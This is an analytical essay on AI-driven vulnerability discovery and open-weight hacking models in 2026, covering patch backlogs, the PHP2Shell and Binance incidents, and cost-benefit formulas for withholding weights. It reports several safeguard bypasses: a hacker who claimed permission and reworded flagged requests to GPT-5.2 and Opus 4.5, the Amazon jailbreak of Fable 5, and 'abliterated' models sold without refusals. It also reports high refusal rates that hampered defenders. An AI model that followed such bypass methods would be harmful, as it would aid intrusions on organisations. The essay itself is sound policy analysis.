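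Fixes have come more slowly in Anthropic's own scan of open-source software. By early June, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97 of them, or 6%. By November the fixed share had doubled to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known fix had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. These figures somewhat understate progress, because some reports are recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Some of the unfixed reports may also be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check.

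Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has since published more, which Garrity (2026) checked in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. He counted 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, against 421 on its summary page. Either count is a small share of the flaws found. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical severity, but maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

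Lack of time is a large part of the reason. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for several large projects, described his processes as "bursting at the seams" in the same mailing list discussion as Lang.

Companies that fix their own code do much better. Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox flaws in its row of the table, 180 of which it rated high severity. Business customers of a separate Anthropic product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributes that speed largely to the customers owning the code. Opus 4.7 is generally available and weaker than Mythos Preview, so who fixes a flaw seems to matter more than which model finds it.

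Z.ai's scan is harder to judge. Cornelißen examined the public register on August 18, when 53 of the 2,436 findings were public and the rest were under embargo. One security company, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the findings, and university laboratories had submitted many others. The total therefore reflects the work of a large group of people as well as a model. Without a count of fixes, the total is evidence that the group can find flaws, but it is of little use for judging how much safer the software has become.

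### OpenAI's turn towards patching

OpenAI runs its programmes for defenders under the name Daybreak. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Daybreak* (2026) that it was shifting its emphasis from finding flaws to patching them automatically. One part of this shift is Patch the Planet, in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check every finding by hand before it reaches a maintainer. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in its first week the programme found hundreds of bugs and produced 64 proposed code changes and 51 issue reports across 19 projects. The hand checks save maintainers from false alarms but limit how many projects the programme can reach.

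OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes the much larger Linux scan, which confirmed 948 flaws that would each give an ordinary user full control of a computer, and generated a patch for every one. The scan cost $1.2 million. With the same tools, the older GPT-5.6 Sol built exploits for only 166 flaws, according to Bot Mutiny. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI sent the Linux developers 304 critical findings with suggested fixes.

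*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a cost of roughly $1,280 per flaw, or about $1.2 million in total. An attacker with an equally good model might need to pay for only one flaw, while defenders have to pay for all 948. But $1.2 million is very little to spend on software that runs much of the internet, and defenders need to pay only once to benefit every Linux user.

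Patching seems to be starting to catch up. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes have outnumbered bug reports in one part of the Linux kernel. But Linux has many paid developers, so a small project with one volunteer may not see the same improvement for a long time.

### Z.ai's case for open access

So far the main defensive programmes have mostly relied on closed models. Z.ai argues that this leaves too many people out, and that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools instead of a few closed providers controlling them (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). Z.ai also announced an "Open Source Shield" programme to audit selected projects and give defenders access to its models.

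OpenAI's own figures support the complaint. The company tested how often its models would carry out advanced security requests, such as building an exploit chain. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests. Daybreak Blue, the lower of two tiers for approved defenders, raised that only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for the higher tier, Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Defenders without Red access could therefore get almost no help with this kind of work, though Blue covers more routine tasks such as reviewing code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had run into high refusal rates.

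Even approved defenders may have to wait for access. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected Daybreak Red customers, and EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the company gave no date for offering it to the others.

Hugging Face is the best example of a defender using an open model in an emergency. When OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in its defence, according to Baptista and Chen. A company under attack can't wait days for approval to use a closed model. But OpenAI introduced the two tiers in August, after the break-in, and a company that joins before an attack now has a better chance of getting help from a closed model.

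### What vetted access can and cannot replace

The best reply to Z.ai is that vetted access can give defenders better models than attackers have. Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours, compared with 181 for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. If defenders use the stronger model to find and fix vulnerabilities, most of those an attacker could find with the weaker one should already be fixed. Publishing the stronger model's weights would remove that advantage. In May, Anthropic argued that no company, itself included, had safeguards good enough to prevent serious misuse of a model like Mythos Preview.

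Vetting also doesn't have to exclude small teams. OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations if they verify their identity, agree to monitoring and limits on use, and protect their accounts with hardware keys. Projects that join Patch the Planet get subscriptions, credits and expert help. Their maintainers lose little privacy by sending code to a closed model, because the code is already public.

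Rules or contracts may forbid a hospital or defence contractor to send code and network details to an outside company. In that case, even the best vetted programme is useless for work that depends on them, whereas a team with the weights can do all of it in-house. Cornelißen considers this the most important difference between open and closed models for a head of security.

Having the weights also makes a team independent of the provider, which can raise its prices, change its rules or close an account, perhaps in the middle of an incident. A downloaded copy keeps working, and the team can retrain it on the company's own systems. Open models are usually cheaper too, as AISI's cost comparisons showed.

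Not every small team can take advantage of this, because running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes expensive hardware. Cornelißen mentions software that runs GLM-5.2, which is the same size, in about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading parts of the model from disk as needed, but it is slow. It might be acceptable for scanning a program over a weekend but useless during an attack. Many small teams would instead rent the model from a hosting company. They could still switch hosts, but they would have to send their code outside the organization.

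Defenders need weights for some private code, and may need them in some emergencies. For public code, where most of the large programmes have searched, access to a model without its weights is usually enough, and the harder problem is that maintainers have too little time. An open model can help a maintainer write patches, but it also lets thousands more people send reports, and lets attackers search the same code without reporting anything. While thousands of reported flaws remain unfixed, releasing the weights of a model that is better at finding flaws would probably help attackers more than it helps the volunteers who maintain public code.

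## What damage has followed the release of GLM-5.3?

Nobody has publicly linked GLM-5.3 to any of the main attacks reported in October 2026, the second month after Z.ai released its weights. One cost far more than $500 million, but the thieves got in by deceiving employees of a cryptocurrency exchange. In another, suspected Chinese hackers used several AI tools to break into about two dozen firewalls. Too little time has passed, and the attackers' tools are too well hidden, to conclude that the release was safe.

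### How Z.ai released the model

When Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 on August 14, it gave access first to selected security partners. Baptista and Chen report that the company planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It had also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a release.

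Z.ai published the weights on August 28. According to Cornelißen, Z.ai acknowledged on the model's page that its hacking skills had developed faster than expected and that the gains were largest "further up the exploitation chain".

Most of the restrictions stopped mattering once anyone could download the model, and the licence adds few of its own. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, the licence allows fine-tuning and commercial use, and requires a security review only from organisations with more than $10 billion in yearly revenue that want to offer the model as a service. That requirement wouldn't apply to a criminal gang, whose revenue would be far lower and which would ignore the licence anyway.

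### What people had predicted

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, collects three of the well-known warnings from April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. In announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic predicted that hacking capabilities like Mythos's would soon spread, and said the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expected Mythos to give attackers zero-day exploits for nearly all the world's software, and wrote that "it would be chaos". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.

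On August 17, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open models with near-frontier hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Some of these predictions are easier to check than others. Anthropic's could still be right if autumn passes without severe effects, because "could be severe" gives no probability. Brockman's is right only if attacks rise measurably. Wiblin's is the boldest, though it doesn't quantify "disaster".

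Others thought the spread was unavoidable or bearable. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these capabilities from malicious users. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* expected criminals with open models to do billions of dollars of damage, but treated this as a smaller worry than a takeover by superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was too late to respond. Hacking harms are visible, so society can react to them. That is a fair reason to wait for evidence about hacking in general, but a weaker reason to publish a particular model, because nobody can recall its weights once the evidence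 arrives.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, became the best-known voice on the other side. In April, he had conceded in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open model as good as Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, because computer systems were already vulnerable. A little over a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, he was more confident. He argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the Mythos level and little had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos openly in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

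The limited damage in the autumn is poor evidence that an April release of Mythos Preview's weights would have been harmless, or that Wiblin and Mowshowitz were wrong about April. GLM-5.3 appeared almost five months after Mythos Preview, and defenders had used those months. Glasswing partners had found thousands of serious flaws, and Mozilla had fixed hundreds in Firefox. If Mythos's weights had been released in April, attackers could have used the model on software that nobody had yet searched with a model that good.

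### The PHP emergency

Lambert was no longer confident by the end of the month. On October 21, the PHP Foundation released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Together, the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let someone without an account run code on a web server. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported that security researchers had found them in audits using models from OpenAI and Google. Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) described widespread warnings in the news and on social media, and a rush to respond by organisations around the world.

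Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to exploit PHP2Shell to October 17, four days before the patches, and reports mass activity soon after the patches came out. Many servers were also running outdated versions of PHP.

Very few of the attempts are known to have worked. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, as of October 26 there was no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation and no sign of mass exploitation. A research group in Delft had recorded more than 50,000 attack requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries, but only 171 of those addresses had gone beyond probing to send attack code or programs that install it, and it was unclear how much of that code worked. Adel Karimi, a researcher at Perplexity, recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy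 servers that he had deliberately made easy to attack. These showed that the flaws were exploitable, but not that the same code would work on an ordinary website.

The hard part was making an exploit reliable. Servers differ in their PHP version, memory limits and number of processes handling requests, so an exploit that works on one can fail on another. Trail of Bits had built one that, according to its chief executive, Dan Guido, worked against standard configurations with the usual memory protections on and the server under load. The company did not publish it. A criminal who built an equally good exploit could have done far more damage than anyone had by October 26.

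Reports of real break-ins followed within days. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations by October 29, the deadline CISA had given federal agencies to install the patches. Arghire (2026) describes in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* another PHP flaw, reported on November 23, that reopened a similar route for attackers.

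It is unclear how much AI mattered even to the discovery of the bug. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of PHP maintainers knew about it long before the AI audits. If so, people had already found it without the models of 2026. The maintainers lacked a fix, and the same shortage has delayed repairs in other open-source projects.

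### A campaign against firewalls

The best-documented PHP2Shell attack is also the clearest recent case of hackers using models from companies that publish their weights. The Israeli security company Dream recovered files from an operation that it attributes to a Chinese group. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) sets out the steps:

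1. The attackers used FOFA, a Chinese search engine for internet-connected devices, to find about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages anyone could reach.
2. A custom scanner asked each one for its software version, and about 5,000 answered.
3. The attackers kept those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran one particular old version of PHP, which left 240.
4. An automated program attacked all 240. It used PHP2Shell to get in, and then Fragnesia, a Linux flaw public since May, to gain full control.

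Roughly one attempt in ten succeeded. Greig reports 24 compromised firewalls, while The Hacker News reports 25 compromised servers. On 22 of the firewalls, the attackers left only a web shell, a hidden page that lets them return later. They concentrated on a network affiliated with the US government, where they took login details and a list of the organisation's users. Dream believes the attackers probably still had access when it published its findings.

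The damage in dollars is unknown. If each of the 24 break-ins had cost $1.7 million, the higher of CISA's two median figures for an incident, the total would be about $41 million, or 8% of SB 1047's threshold. The $1.7 million figure is probably too high for the firewalls where the attackers left only a web shell, and it may be too low for the government network, because stolen secrets are hard to value in dollars.

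The attackers had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They also had aiscan, an AI attack platform they had set up with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi. Dream also thought the consistent style of nearly 40 scripts pointed to AI. None of this establishes whether a model wrote the exploit, or which one.

The attackers who used DeepSeek and Kimi may not have downloaded any weights, because the developers of both models also sell access to them over the internet. If the attackers paid for that access, withholding the weights would have made no difference unless the developers had also screened their customers.

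Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher at the company Expel, told Greig that the attackers looked like a known Chinese group that specialises in firewalls, routers and similar equipment. AI may have saved such a group weeks of work, but the group could probably have carried out the attack without it. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo warned that attackers could search for exposed operational technology in the same way, and much of that equipment runs old software that nobody will update.

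### Other signs of misuse

Attackers were using openly available AI tools before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. In the week of the August 14 announcement, Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent is the program that runs a model and gives it tools, so an open-source agent can use a closed model.

It has also become easier to use an open model without its safeguards. Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, lists two companies that sell online access to "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse requests. One of the companies offers a version of DeepSeek. Customers don't need expensive chips or any knowledge of how to retrain a model. This makes misuse more likely, but it is not evidence of any particular attack.

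On October 23, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, linked a breach at a European government agency to PHP2Shell, but it withdrew the link two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. The summary of The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) also mentioned signs of AI agents in that breach. AI agents may have been involved, but the breach is no longer evidence that attackers used them to exploit the PHP flaws.

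### GitLab and Binance

GitLab, a platform where companies store and build software, also disclosed critical flaws in October. Lambert says the GitLab and PHP2Shell disclosures led people to call the month "Black October". A serious flaw in such a platform could let an attacker tamper with many companies' software at once, much as NotPetya's makers tampered with a Ukrainian tax program. Lambert does not connect the GitLab flaws to any loss, and their disclosure does not show that anyone exploited them.

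Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, had stopped withdrawals by October 29 and later put its loss from the theft at $6.34 billion. Security experts called it the largest theft of digital coins ever, according to CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist* (2026).

Binance traced the theft to an intrusion that had lasted months. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the attackers reached the computers of engineers who worked on its digital wallets through a fake recruitment process and a tampered download of a developer tool. They also used Binance's internal AI tools. The unauthorised withdrawals then lasted nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

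Radar Digital also reports that $2.85 billion of the stolen money has been blocked. Even if Binance recovers all of that, the remaining $3.49 billion is seven times SB 1047's dollar threshold. Binance had replenished 98% of the affected assets by October 31, which protected customers but reduced the loss only if the coins were recovered from the thieves.

The exchange is much less likely to count as critical infrastructure. It let customers trade and withdraw the main currencies again on November 1. Customers had withdrawn a net $3.64 billion, or 2.1% of its holdings. Because the company could absorb the theft within days, the theft did not have a debilitating effect on the economy of California or anywhere else.

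The case for blaming an open model is weaker still. An intrusion that lasted months may well have begun before August 28, and a fake job interview does not require a model that can write browser exploits. The attackers could have used Binance's AI tools whether or not anyone had published GLM-5.3, though their doing so is a warning to companies that give such tools access to sensitive systems. Lambert also cautions that cryptocurrency companies had a long history of large thefts before AI could hack, which makes them a poor place to look for a new kind of harm.

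### The October events and the five tests

The table applies the tests drawn from SB 1047 to each event. Because these events have already happened, the last column covers what each one implies about the likelihood of a much larger attack with an open model.

| Event | Damage | Target | Model's role | Possible without an open model? | Likelihood of critical harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on PHP servers | No total known | Websites of all kinds | OpenAI and Google models helped find the flaws; attackers' use mostly unknown | Yes, for finding the bug | Higher while old servers stay unpatched; no estimate |
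| Firewall campaign | Unknown; perhaps $41 million or less | A US government-affiliated network; other owners unknown | AI probably helped with scripts; which model is unknown | Probably, for an experienced group | Unknown; the attackers left ways back in |
| GitLab disclosures | Unknown | Software developers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Binance theft | $6.34 billion taken | Probably not critical infrastructure | Attackers used Binance's own AI tools; no known role for an open model | Probably | Little bearing on open models |

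None of the four cases is known to satisfy all five tests. The Binance case meets the damage test but probably not the target test. The firewall campaign comes closest on the model's role but seems far too small. Some entries are still unknown, and a single finding about the government network could change its row considerably.

### Lambert's partial retreat

On October 30, after the PHP emergency and the first news from Binance, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous, and that he was no expert in cybersecurity. He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also admitted that he should have given more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without exaggerating it.

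He argued that the chaos had so far affected only people who run large digital products, but he thought that could change. In his view, little separated technology companies having to work extra hard from public infrastructure failing. He cited Epoch AI's Firefox attack as an example of the remaining obstacles, because a hacker with that exploit must still set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

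This is a sensible revision, and it brings Lambert's view close to Brockman's, who had predicted an acceleration. They now disagree mainly about how much acceleration is tolerable. The events of October can't settle that, in part because the flaw that caused the most alarm was found using models from OpenAI and Google.

### What a few months can show

Very large attacks are rare, so a short period without one is weak evidence. Suppose they happen at random at an average rate of $r$ per year. The chance of seeing none in $t$ years is

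$$e^{-rt}$$

Counting WannaCry, attacks on critical infrastructure have caused about three losses above $500 million in ten years, or 0.3 a year. Lambert wrote his reassessment 63 days after the release. At the old rate, the chance of no such attack in that time was 95%. If GLM-5.3 had made such attacks ten times as frequent, the chance would still have been 60%. The absence of a catastrophe by October 30 would have been surprising, with less than a 5% chance, only if the release had multiplied the rate by nearly 60.

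So Lambert's observation is evidence against the most extreme predictions, but hardly any against a tenfold rise in risk. With a tenfold rise, the chance of no such attack in the first 99 days after the release, through December 5, would still be 44%. Smaller attacks are the right test of Brockman's prediction, and they are common enough to reveal a change sooner. But the Rapid7 figures on exploited flaws stop at the end of September, barely a month after the weights were released.

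Attackers may also be waiting to act. The thieves at Binance spent months inside before they took anything, and the firewall attackers left most of their victims alone after making sure they could return. An intruder who used GLM-5.3 to enter a power company in September might do nothing visible until the following year. EternalBlue is a partial counterexample, since WannaCry and NotPetya quickly followed its leak. But EternalBlue was a finished exploit that worked on a huge number of similar machines, while a person who downloads GLM-5.3 still has to choose a target, pay for computing and build the exploit.

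Investigators may not be able to tell which model contributed to harm, especially if it ran on a private machine. Dream learned which tools the firewall attackers had used only because it recovered their files, which most investigators don't get to do. Public reports therefore probably overstate the share of attacks that involve closed models.

Defenders had plenty of warning. Government agencies urged everyone to install the PHP patches at once, and security teams worked through the month to do it. Lambert mentions a report that emergency responders were under strain, which he took as a sign that the system was working. The damage figures don't include the cost of that work. Defenders would have a harder time with a less publicized attack, or with a flaw in equipment that its owner can't patch.

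Moonshot had promised to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4. If it did, GLM-5.3 was the strongest open hacking model for only about 68 days, and its effects are difficult to isolate after that because attackers who started later could have used either model.

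## What would withholding the weights prevent, and at what cost?

Withholding weights mostly delays the public's access to a new level of hacking skill. The delay can last a few months if the model is at the frontier, but there is almost none if the model is behind the best open one. In the meantime, programmers and small companies go without a model they could have used for ordinary work, because hacking skill is hard to separate from coding skill.

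### How much a delay is worth

Suppose a developer has a model that hacks better than any open one. If the developer keeps the weights private, attackers have to wait until someone else publishes a model as good. The harm averted is

$$\text{harm averted} = r \times D \times (1 - s)$$

Here $r$ is the extra damage per month that attackers would do with the published model, $D$ is the delay in months, and $s$ is the share of attackers who would use another equally good model in the meantime.

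AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months has a midpoint of 5.5. If half of the attackers would find a substitute, averting $500 million of damage requires

$$r = \frac{\$500 \text{ million}}{5.5 \times 0.5} \approx \$182 \text{ million a month}$$

Nobody has measured $r$ or $s$, so this is only an illustration of scale. By the estimates given earlier, WannaCry, NotPetya (counting only its direct victims) and the Change Healthcare attack caused about $8.9 billion of damage in total, which averages $74 million a month over ten years. An extra $182 million a month would raise damage from very large attacks to about three and a half times that rate. That would be a large increase, but the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release can't rule it out.

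The result depends heavily on both assumptions. The table shows how much extra damage a release would have to cause each month for withholding the weights to avert $500 million. The shortest delay in the table is 68 days, which is how long GLM-5.3 was due to be the strongest open hacking model. The longest is nine months, the upper end of the six-to-nine-month American lead over China that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, estimated in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

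| Delay | No attackers have a substitute | Half do | 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 months | $227 million | $455 million | $2.3 billion |
| 5.5 months | $91 million | $182 million | $909 million |
| 9 months | $56 million | $111 million | $556 million |

The formula treats all attackers alike, so it can mislead if the most destructive ones are also the best at finding substitutes. It also adds up damage from unrelated attacks, whereas SB 1047's $500 million threshold for critical harm applied to one attack or a connected series. Thousands of small thefts resulting from a release could total $182 million a month without causing a critical harm.

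### Developers who are behind

A company that published a model only as good as GLM-5.2 today would give attackers very little, because they can already download GLM-5.3. For that company $D$ is zero, so withholding the weights would prevent no harm. Models that are much easier to run are an exception, because an equally capable model that fit on a laptop would reach people who can't afford the hardware for GLM-5.3.

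This result applies to one developer acting alone. If all the leading open developers withheld their weights, the delay could be much longer. But the strongest open hacking models come from Chinese companies, and an American law against publishing weights would not bind those companies.

Beijing had reportedly considered limiting overseas access to China's best models, according to a November 2026 report on Chinese open models by the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China. If it did so, fewer attackers would have a substitute for a withheld American model, and an American developer's decision to withhold would matter much more. An estimate of $s$ made today could therefore be badly wrong within a year.

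### What attackers would use instead

Criminals have shown interest in open models from abroad. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to ignore its restrictions, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards already allowed help with developing exploits, so hackers may hardly have needed to bypass them. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but usually complied after a few more attempts.

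The House Homeland Security Committee's report describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, all within days in late September and early October. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This possible case of real damage is more relevant than most of the autumn's attacks because banks are critical infrastructure. But if the reports are right, withholding GLM-5.3 would not have prevented the break-ins, because the attacker used another company's model.

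Attackers can also misuse closed models. Uren describes a hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. Security researchers at OALABS obtained his files and found that he gave the models vague, unskilled instructions and let them work out the rest. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he got around this by rewording the request. For this kind of hacking, $s$ may have been close to one even before the open models of 2026.

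Closed models are probably harder to misuse for the most difficult hacking. Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards on a newer model, Claude Fable 5, without finding a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. Misuse is still possible, but someone who wants a browser exploit from the best closed models now faces much more resistance than the hacker in Uren's example did.

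Stolen frontier model weights would mainly help the thief, because a government that stole them would probably keep them secret. If the thief published the weights, withholding them would no longer delay anyone's access.

Distillation, which means training a model on a closed model's answers, is a slower route to its capabilities, but it shortens the time before an open model catches up. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reports on an October proposal to have NIST, the US standards agency, help companies counter distillation. If the guidance worked, it would give defenders more time without anyone having to ban a release.

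### The June 2026 access order

The US government imposed a related kind of restriction in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both for all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

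The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws when given the same tasks. It also reports that every model Anthropic tried could write the demonstration, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic wanted the order lifted, so it had a reason to play down the danger. But if its results are right, attackers without access to Fable 5 could still use other models to do everything the Amazon researchers had got it to do.

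SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open model with very few licence restrictions, on June 13. Within days, tests by the security company Semgrep and others put it in roughly the same range as Claude Mythos at detecting certain flaws. Someone in Paris or Lagos who had just lost access to Fable 5 could download the Chinese model for free instead.

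GLM-5.2 could replace only part of what the order had cut off, so the episode is a weaker example of substitution than its timing suggests. The model was a good substitute for finding flaws but a poor one for exploiting them, with an ExploitBench score less than half that of the older Mythos Preview. The order was also reversible, unlike the publication of weights. The government allowed Mythos 5 back for some American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

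The suspension was short, but it cut off foreign organisations that had been using Mythos 5 for defence. To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding. One security researcher told Axios that limits on American models could leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate attacks.

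### Can a model code well without hacking well?

A developer could avoid the dilemma by publishing a model that writes good software but can't break into it. Z.ai's experience suggests this is difficult, since GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits grew well beyond what the company had aimed for.

Z.ai's training method helps explain the surprise. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company needed more practice environments than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them and, for some tasks, design the rewards. When a company automates that work, its engineers may not know everything the training rewards.

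The test results on Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 also contain evidence that the two skills do not always go together. All figures are percentages except those for ExploitGym, a set of 869 tasks in which a model must build a working exploit.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 81.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
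| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 80.0 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 32.2 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved in six hours) | 39 | 130 | 70 |

Kimi K3 matches GLM-5.3 on the two coding tests but is much worse at building exploits, which suggests that coding and hacking are not the same skill. GLM-5.3 improved on GLM-5.2 at everything, but Z.ai had deliberately added training tasks that rewarded finding flaws. A developer that left such tasks out might end up with a model more like Kimi K3.

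Leaving out hacking training would reduce the danger without removing it. Kimi K3 still took over a simulated company network in one of ten runs. Someone with the weights could also add that training. OpenAI tried this with gpt-oss in 2025 and gained little, but Z.ai's later success with post-training suggests that a well-funded group could now do much better, though a criminal working alone probably could not.

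Another approach is to remove dangerous knowledge after training, which researchers call machine unlearning. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that critics have found these methods either weaken useful skills or are too easy to get around, but says it is too early to give up on them. That assessment covers risky knowledge in general, and hacking looks like one of the harder cases. To repair PumpDesk's login page, a model has to understand what an overlong name does to the program. A model that no longer understood this would be a worse attacker, but it would also write more login pages with the same flaw.

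Anthropic separates the two skills differently, using filters on its own machines to stop Fable 5 from doing most of the dangerous work. A developer of open weights can't copy this method, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

For now, a rule against publishing strong hacking models would also restrict strong coding models. How many it restricted would depend on the test it used. A rule that used coding scores as a warning sign would treat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 alike, but one that counted completed exploits would treat them differently, since Kimi K3 finished none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

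### What restriction costs

Honest users also lose something each month that a model's weights stay private. Let $b$ be the monthly value that they would get from the release, and let $u$ be the share of them who have another model as good for their purposes. Withholding does more good than harm if

$$r(1 - s) > b(1 - u)$$

The length of the delay multiplies both sides, so it cancels out. A longer delay raises the stakes without changing which side is larger.

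If attackers can easily switch to another model, withholding the weights prevents less hacking, but it also burdens honest users such as start-ups less, because they can switch too. Honest users may even find switching easier than attackers do, because they can buy access to a closed model that turns attackers away. This difference favours withholding. However, closed models work less well for people who can't send their data to an outside company, including some defenders.

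Relying on closed models also works less well for people with little money. On a set of nine tests of useful work, GLM-5.3 scored 60 and cost $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 and cost $2.34. For many start-ups, three points would not be worth more than three times the price. Even AISI, which takes the risks of open models seriously, needs access to a model's weights for some of its safety research.

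Lambert and Xu (2026) make the broadest case against restriction in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*. They argue that open source has supported education, innovation and competition for decades. Students learn from it, founders build on it without paying a large company, and Linux kept Microsoft from controlling the operating system market. They see open models as the only counterweight to Anthropic and OpenAI, and warn that an American ban would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

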